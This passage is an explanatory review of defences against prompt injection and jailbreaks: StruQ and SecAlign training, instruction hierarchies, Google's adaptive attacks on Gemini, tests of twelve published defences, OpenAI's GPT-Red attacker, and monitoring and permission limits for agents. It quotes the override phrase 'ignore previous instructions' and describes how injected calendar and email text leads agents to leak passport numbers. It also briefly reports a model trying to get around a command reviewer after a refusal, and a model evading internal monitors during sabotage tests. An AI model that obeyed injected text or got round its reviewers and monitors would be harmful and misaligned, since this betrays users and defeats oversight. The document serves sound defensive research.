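The result in the last row is partly due to software that deletes the real markers from the data before the model reads it. The software doesn't catch attacks that use slightly different markers, but training reduced their success rate from about 90% to at most 1%.

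The training had little effect on usefulness. A judge model chose Llama-7B's answers over those of an older OpenAI model 67.2% of the time before the training and 67.6% after. For Mistral-7B, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

SecAlign also reduced the success of hand-written attacks to zero in five models. It did better than StruQ against attacks that search for effective text. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the highest success rate for these attacks was 8% with SecAlign and 45% with StruQ, though attackers have since found stronger methods. SecAlign didn't lower the judge's score for that model, whereas StruQ lowered it by about 4.5 points. Most of these tests injected the same request, to print a particular word, so they cover much less than a real attacker could ask for.

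OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to more than two levels. The developer's system message has the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then outside material such as tool output. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher priority. OpenAI used the method in its 2024 model GPT-4o mini. According to Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, the model's training rewarded the right behaviour but did not use rejected answers to teach it to resist injections.

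OpenAI had not released an implementation, so Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini through its public interface, using a dummy tool that returned the hostile text. An attack with "ignore previous instructions" succeeded 1% of the time. The same attack never succeeded against SecAlign, but SecAlign was tested on different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training is better.

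#### What went wrong in agents

SecAlign reduced usefulness much more when researchers applied it to a larger model and tested that model on more than single questions. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, used SecAlign to train Llama-3.3-70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use software tools. The model completed 6.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% before training.

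Part of the cause was that the hostile text always came at the end in training, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues made two changes. They put about half of the injections at the start of the data, and they had the model itself write both the preferred and the rejected answers before training began. To get the preferred answer, they gave it the prompt without the injection. To get the rejected one, they gave it only the injected task. The results show that the model needed both changes:

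| Position of hostile text | Writer of the answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| End | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Start or end | An old OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| Start or end | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

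SEP tests models on simpler instruction-following tasks. The zeros for AgentDojo are weaker evidence of protection than they seem, because a model that rarely does anything is hard to hijack. Training Llama on GPT-5's answers protected it less than training it on its own answers, even though GPT-5 was a far better model, perhaps because some of the training taught Llama to imitate GPT-5's style.

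The jump to 84.5% is specific to this model. Before the training, it often misused its tools or repeated steps, and the training happened to fix those faults. In three other models, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points, which is probably a better guide to how much the training reduces usefulness. On seven other tests of usefulness, Llama-3.3-70B's scores fell by at most 2.7 points.

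OpenAI's GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% on AgentDojo but 52.6% on SEP in the same study. Commercial models have other protections, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the instruction hierarchy. But they show that resistance to injections in one setting may not carry over to another.

### Obeying the right text and repairing damaged text

None of this shows that component-aware augmentation would work. In the Python example, a developer following Zheng and colleagues would corrupt the instruction, perhaps to "Please generate a pyth@on function for the provided task," and leave the data unchanged. Training would still reward the is_prime function.

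The model has to ignore a readable sentence in the dinosaur example, whereas here it has to follow a damaged one in full. A model could learn to ignore every question about dinosaurs and still fail to follow an instruction because of a typo. The StruQ and SecAlign tests can't detect this failure, because they only cover attacks that leave the developer's instruction unchanged.

The correct answer is also easier to determine for injections. Adding a question about dinosaurs doesn't change what the developer wants, so the original answer remains correct, while changing the directive may change what the developer wants. Trusted and untrusted text differ in where they came from, which the software can often track. The boundary between a directive and additional information is less clear, as Zheng and colleagues' conflicting labels showed. The developer would need those labels to build the training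 data, though not to run the trained model.

The two kinds of training might interfere with each other. A model may learn to cope with damaged directives by inferring the task from the rest of the prompt, as Alajrami and colleagues suspect theirs did. If the directive is missing and an email in the prompt contains an instruction, such a model might take its task from the email. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a developer who wants both kinds of robustness should test for it.

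The failure in *Meta-SecAlign* applies more directly here. If the directive always comes first and is usually the damaged part, a model might learn to discount the first sentence of a prompt instead of repairing it. Varying the order of the components during training would make that shortcut less useful.

### An experiment to test the recipe

The following design is a proposal, and none of the researchers above has run it. It would fine-tune three copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same number of examples and training steps. One copy would see only clean prompts. For the other two, half of the examples would be clean and half altered, with the same total number of altered words. The only difference between these two would be where the alterations fall. For the film-review prompt, the shares might be:

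| Component | Words | Even alterations | Weighted alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 8 | 22% | 5% |
| Directive | 9 | 24% | 60% |
| Additional information | 7 | 19% | 25% |
| Output formatting | 6 | 16% | 5% |
| Examples | 7 | 19% | 5% |

The even shares follow from the number of words, but the weighted shares are made up. In a real experiment, researchers should set the weighted shares by measuring which alterations harm the model most, using prompts not used elsewhere in the study.

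The review itself has to be kept out of the directive and left unaltered. If it counted as part of the directive, the directive would contain most of the words in many prompts, and alterations spread evenly across the prompt would already fall mostly there. Training a fourth copy of the model with the same weights assigned to the wrong components would show whether measuring fragility is worth the effort.

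All the copies should also group their training examples into batches (the sets of examples behind each update to the weights) in the same way, because a difference in batches could easily be mistaken for an effect of aiming. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models on many phrasings of 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from new kinds of task. For the smaller models, the most reliable method was to use only one phrasing in each batch. With this method, Llama3.2-1B scored 0.363 on the worst phrasing, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.210 after training on one phrasing per dataset. Putting every phrasing of an example into the same batch worked less well, because the phrasings pulled 57–64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions.

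#### Alterations the model hasn't practised

The test should include kinds of alteration that weren't in the training. For example, models trained on inserted characters and synonyms could be tested on deleted words and rewritten sentences. The test should also include new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested consistency training and a contrastive method, and found that each improved its target measure during training, but the improvement mostly failed to carry over to new tasks. Whatever the method, the gap between the best and worst phrasings remained at 40–57% of performance.

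Another part of the test should change what the directive asks for. In *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (2024), GPT-4 rewrites one requirement at a time, for instance changing "polite" to "casual", and keeps the rest as similar as possible. The right answer then changes too, so a model that has become robust by ignoring the directive would do badly on such pairs of instructions.

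#### Counting failures

A wrong answer to a perturbed prompt should count as a failure only if the model answered the clean prompt correctly. But each copy of the model will answer a slightly different set of clean prompts correctly, and a copy that became worse at the task might be tested only on the easy ones. The fairest comparison uses the prompts that every copy answers correctly when clean, and separately reports each copy's accuracy on all clean prompts. Running the clean prompts twice would show how many answers change by chance.

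The test also has to be large. Suppose alterations to the directive cause failures on 8% of prompts after even training and 6% after weighted training. With separate prompts for each copy, a test would need about 2,550 prompts per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Using the same prompts for all copies would reduce that number. Each kind of training should be run several times, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

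A reliable difference might still be too small to matter. The reduction in users' failures is

G = Σ q_c × g_c

where q_c is the share of users' mistakes that fall in component c, and g_c is how many percentage points of failure the aimed training removes there. In the example, g is 2 points for the directive. If 24% of mistakes fall in the directive and the training makes no difference elsewhere, G is about half a point. If it makes the model slightly worse at handling mistakes in the other components, the total benefit could be zero. Zheng and colleagues measured neither q_c nor g_c.

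### Which answer should the training reward?

Keeping the original answer as the training target makes sense only if the altered prompt still contains enough information to reach it. A typo usually leaves that information in place, but deleting a directive often removes it. In Zheng and colleagues' password task, for example, rewarding the original answer after such a deletion would teach the model to produce a likely number for a password it hasn't seen.

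The ordinary loss encourages this kind of guessing. Suppose many training prompts have lost their directives and now look alike, each with a film review and a request for one word in capitals. If 70% originally asked for the reviewer's opinion and 30% for the film's genre, the loss is lowest when the model gives those readings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so training teaches it how common each task was in the developer's dataset. If the model always chooses the more probable reading, it will answer every such prompt with the reviewer's opinion and be wrong whenever the user wanted the genre.

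A better target would depend on what the alteration destroyed:

| Alteration to the film prompt | What the model can still tell | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|
| "review" becomes "rev@iew" | The whole task | The original answer |
| "positive" disappears from the directive | The task, from the word "negative" and the example | The original answer |
| The directive disappears but the example stays | Probably the task | The original answer, perhaps with the assumption stated |
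| The directive and the example disappear | Only the form of the answer | A question about what the user wants |
| "positive or negative" becomes "long or short" | A different task | A new answer |

The third row is a matter of judgement, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and asking the user costs a, after which the model answers correctly. If the model's best guess about the task is right with probability p, asking is better when

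p < 1 − a / (1 + c)

If the penalty for asking is 0.2 and a wrong answer has no penalty beyond the lost value, the model should ask when p is below 0.8. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, because the agent might pay the wrong person, it should ask when p is below 0.98. The penalty for asking is high if the model runs overnight with nobody there to reply, but low if one reply would correct a template used for thousands of reviews.

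#### The risk of asking too often

Training a model to reject some prompts can make it reject clean ones too. In an early version of StruQ, Chen, Piet and colleagues replaced the markers between instruction and data with fakes in half of the training examples, and trained the model to respond to those examples with a fixed rejection message. The model began to reject some clean prompts, and its usefulness score fell from 67.2% to 60.3%. It also became easier to attack. The strongest of six attacks succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% for an undefended model. Combining the fake markers with ordinary injection training gave worse results than injection training alone.

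Asking about a missing directive is more useful than giving a fixed rejection, and easier for the model to connect with what is wrong. But the same spillover could happen, and the assistant would then ask users about things they have already said.

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as SecAlign does, might limit this. For a prompt that has lost its directive, the preferred answer would be a question and the rejected one a guess. If the directive were intact, the original answer would be preferred over an unnecessary question. The model could write all of these answers itself, which worked better in *Meta-SecAlign* than using answers from another source. Because the two prompts differ only in the directive, the model would have to learn when a question is needed and couldn't lower its loss by asking every time.

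*ASPI* describes attacks on clarification, so an agent trained this way should also accept answers to its questions only from the user. In the three-copy experiment, an unnecessary question on a clean prompt should count as a failure, because otherwise a model that asks about everything would look perfectly robust.

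## Do the defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

The defences usually do not hold against an attacker who adapts. Defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list often fail once the attacker knows about them and can keep trying. The large laboratories have trained recent models to resist far more of these attacks, but some still succeed, so the laboratories also restrict what an agent can do.

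The evidence comes from prompt injection and jailbreaks, because the experiments with altered instructions reveal little about attackers who adapt.

### Why a fixed list misleads

Suppose a developer protects the film-review classifier with a filter that rejects any review containing "ignore previous instructions". If all 100 attacks in the test contain that phrase, the attack success rate falls to zero. An attacker who learns about the filter can get past it by giving the same order in other words.

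Let s(a, D) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence D. A test on a fixed list of n attacks measures the average,

(1/n) × Σ s(aᵢ, D)

but an adaptive attacker looks for the maximum of s(a, D) over every attack they could write. That maximum is at least as high as the average and can be far higher. The list is also biased in the defender's favour, because researchers often collect attacks that worked on older or undefended models.

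The difference persists in recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including almost all that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

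### Repeated attempts

Even a weak attack can work if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allows only one attempt would show a success rate of 2%.

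Independence fails when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In this invented comparison, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average in both cases:

| Attempts | 2% chance on every task | 20% chance on a tenth of tasks, zero on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 15 | 26% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, look like a milder version of the right-hand column. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated software through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single success rate for the model would mean little.

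Attempts may also not be independent because the attacker learns from each failure. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed, so the formula gives too low a figure.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a company attacked its own defences. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event. The text Gemini retrieves contains a hostile instruction, and the earlier conversation contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send the correct detail to the attacker.

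Shi and colleagues used three automated methods, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, to look for hostile texts that would work. They then tested the resulting texts on 500 conversations that the search hadn't used, so a successful text had to work on many different users. They tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in Google's products. Against undefended Gemini 2.0, the best text succeeded in at least 72% of conversations in each of 12 scenarios. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

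#### Eight defences

Shi and colleagues compared eight defences in one of these scenarios, the theft of a passport number through the calendar. For the fixed test, they used hostile texts found by attacking the undefended model. For the adaptive test, they repeated the search with each defence switched on. These are the highest success rates among the three methods:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed | Adaptive |
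|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes injections and shows examples before the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text and tells the model to distrust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
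| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that looks unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The same model checks for an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model checks whether the response obeys the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model compares the response with the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive search did better than the older texts against six of the eight defences. It did worse against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier, but that doesn't make them safe. An attacker can still use the older texts, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide for each defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness.

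Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier kept both figures low. The warning had an advantage because it forbids the exact harm that the test measures. It could also stop an agent from sending a passport number to an airline when the user wants the number sent. Shi and colleagues say the warning worked better than the examples mainly because it came after the retrieved text, but the two defences were also worded differently.

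The user-instruction classifier isn't given the hostile text, so an attacker can't use that text to instruct it directly. The test was also easy, because a request for a summary never calls for sending anyone a passport number. A request like "deal with my inbox" would give the classifier much less to compare the response with, which is another reason to make requests specific. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the classifiers probably suit this simple test and may do worse against attacks with several steps.

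#### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools and private details.
2. They used their automated methods to produce thousands of hostile texts that worked, and inserted them.
3. They produced a safe answer to each by adding the warning to the prompt, and kept only answers that did the user's task and ignored the attacker's.

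The model then learned to give the safe answer without the warning. Google also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses.

On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, with hostile texts found by attacking Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 92% against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The set used five tools that weren't in the training, so the model seemed to have learned something general. A new search against Gemini 2.5 gave a less encouraging result:

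| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by about 47% on average, which means 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, TAP, whose success rate fell by 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which might explain the difference for TAP. However, the other two methods' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email, so the protection didn't depend simply on practice with the tool.

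The contrast between 18% and 94.6% exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the 18% covers a large set of hostile texts while the 94.6% is for the single most effective text in one scenario. Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in ways other than this training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the training's effect. Still, Shi and colleagues conclude that the fixed test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness, and their figures support that conclusion.

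Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning had already limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection here came from one sentence of instruction and a little from the training. The training did not obviously reduce the model's performance, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored level with other leading models on a public ranking when it came out.

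### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that published defences fail. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using an attack method suited to each. None of the 12 was robust. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

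Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, both rely on wording. In a fixed test on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A third defence that relies on wording, a safety prompt that software had optimised against known jailbreaks, failed at least 96% of the time.

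Spotlighting and sandwiching both try to make the intended task clearer. They stopped the attacks on the list but not an attacker who searched for new ones. Sandwiching did much worse than the warning tested on Gemini, although both add text after the untrusted material. Sandwiching only repeats the task, whereas the warning forbids a particular action. The attacks and tests also differed, so the warning might well have failed under Nasr and colleagues' methods.

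Other defences on the list rely on training. They include StruQ and *Meta-SecAlign*, which teach a model to ignore instructions in outside data, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. StruQ and *Meta-SecAlign* had stopped nearly all hand-written attacks but didn't hold against attackers who adapted.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence on its own. They didn't study how hard it was. Their figures therefore don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed against a product with several layers of protection. The tests also varied from one defence to another, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

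### Training against an attacker that improves

A developer can also train the attacker and the defender together. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an unreleased model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and a group of defending models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

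This is a form of adversarial training, and it requires a lot of computation. OpenAI compares the scale of GPT-Red's training to that of some of its largest runs for improving a model after its initial training.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override higher-priority instructions worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

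The 0.05% is hard to interpret, because GPT-Red also generated attacks for the model's training. OpenAI used new scenarios for the test, but a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. In a copy of an earlier public competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

### Figures for models from 2026

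Developers now publish more about repeated and adaptive attacks, but a figure means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from two very different tests, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Test | Type of attack | Attempts counted | Success rate | Earlier model |
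|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | Fixed list of 1,810 attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test with GPT-Red | Automated attacker that revises its attempts | Average for one query | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by Gray Swan | Probably a fixed list | 15 | 2.0% | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of 40, partly because one counts 15 attempts and the other averages over single queries. If queries were independent, a success rate of 0.21% per query would give an attacker about a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 queries. The Gray Swan figures don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 is safer, because the lists of attacks and the safeguards may have differed. Each figure does suggest a large improvement over the same company's earlier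 model.

The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how hard the attackers tried in each scenario. Anthropic has since released newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

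OpenAI's jailbreak tests use a stricter measure that other developers could copy. Attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training, which avoids the problem with GPT-Red's 0.05%.

### What a partial defence is worth

A defence that a determined attacker can break may still prevent most of the harm. Shi and colleagues argue that combining several imperfect defences makes attacks harder and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to detect.

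How much this helps depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose someone sends the same hostile calendar invitation to 10,000 people whose agents all read it. If the defence cuts the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, the attacker steals 620 passport numbers instead of 9,460, a reduction of over 90%. But if the attacker wants one particular person's data and can keep sending new invitations, a low success rate may only delay the theft.

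Monitoring changes that calculation. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of alerting somebody who then stops the attacker. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker stopped, an attacker whose attempts work half the time has a 91% chance of succeeding before being stopped. For an attacker whose attempts work 2% of the time, the chance is only 17%. Without monitoring, both would eventually succeed. A partial defence therefore helps much more when someone is watching for failed attempts.

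Attackers can hide their failed attempts from monitoring by practising elsewhere. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office, first in a simulation and then on the live machine. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Monitoring the live machine would have missed the failed attempts in the simulation.

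Shi and colleagues' own results give only mixed support to the argument about cost. TAP needed 2,160 queries in each scenario to find its best text against Gemini 2.5, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it had needed against Gemini 2.0. In the email scenario, the best text worked on about half as many conversations as it had against Gemini 2.0, but in the calendar scenario it worked almost as well.

Partial defences are easier to justify when nobody is attacking, because the average failure rate then matters more than the worst case. Clear instructions and training on altered prompts can lower that rate even if neither would stop a determined attacker.

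### Limits outside the model

Developers also use software to restrict what an agent can do, because this doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. If an agent has no permission to send messages, a hostile email can't make it send one. A security expert quoted by Fortune argues that browser agents are risky because people give them authority without strong isolation or a clear permission model.

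Confirmation is a second safeguard. OpenAI gives its agents a policy that lists when they must ask the user for approval, for example before making a purchase. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. These are the shares of runs with bad outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
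|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and the newer one only slightly, and it didn't reduce data leaks by GPT-6 Astra. These tests mostly measure mistakes in difficult conditions, so they don't show how well the policy would work against an adaptive injection.

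This policy is also only text the model reads. An attacker who can get the model to make a payment might get it to skip the question too. Software that holds the payment until the user presses a button is more reliable, provided the model can't press the button. The user still has to read the request, since attacks on Operator succeeded far more often when Liao and colleagues simulated a user who approved everything.

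In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer) and can block them. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of test runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker might be able to fool both it and the coding model.

OpenAI also monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's work with tools, but the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Besides training, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also lists safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after release, and action against abusive accounts.

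Shi and colleagues recommend combining training against attacks with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component and puts the protection in the surrounding system. Strict designs can make an agent less useful, as Seip and colleagues found with theirs. But some restrictions barely reduce usefulness, such as denying an email assistant permission to send messages when its only job is to summarise them.
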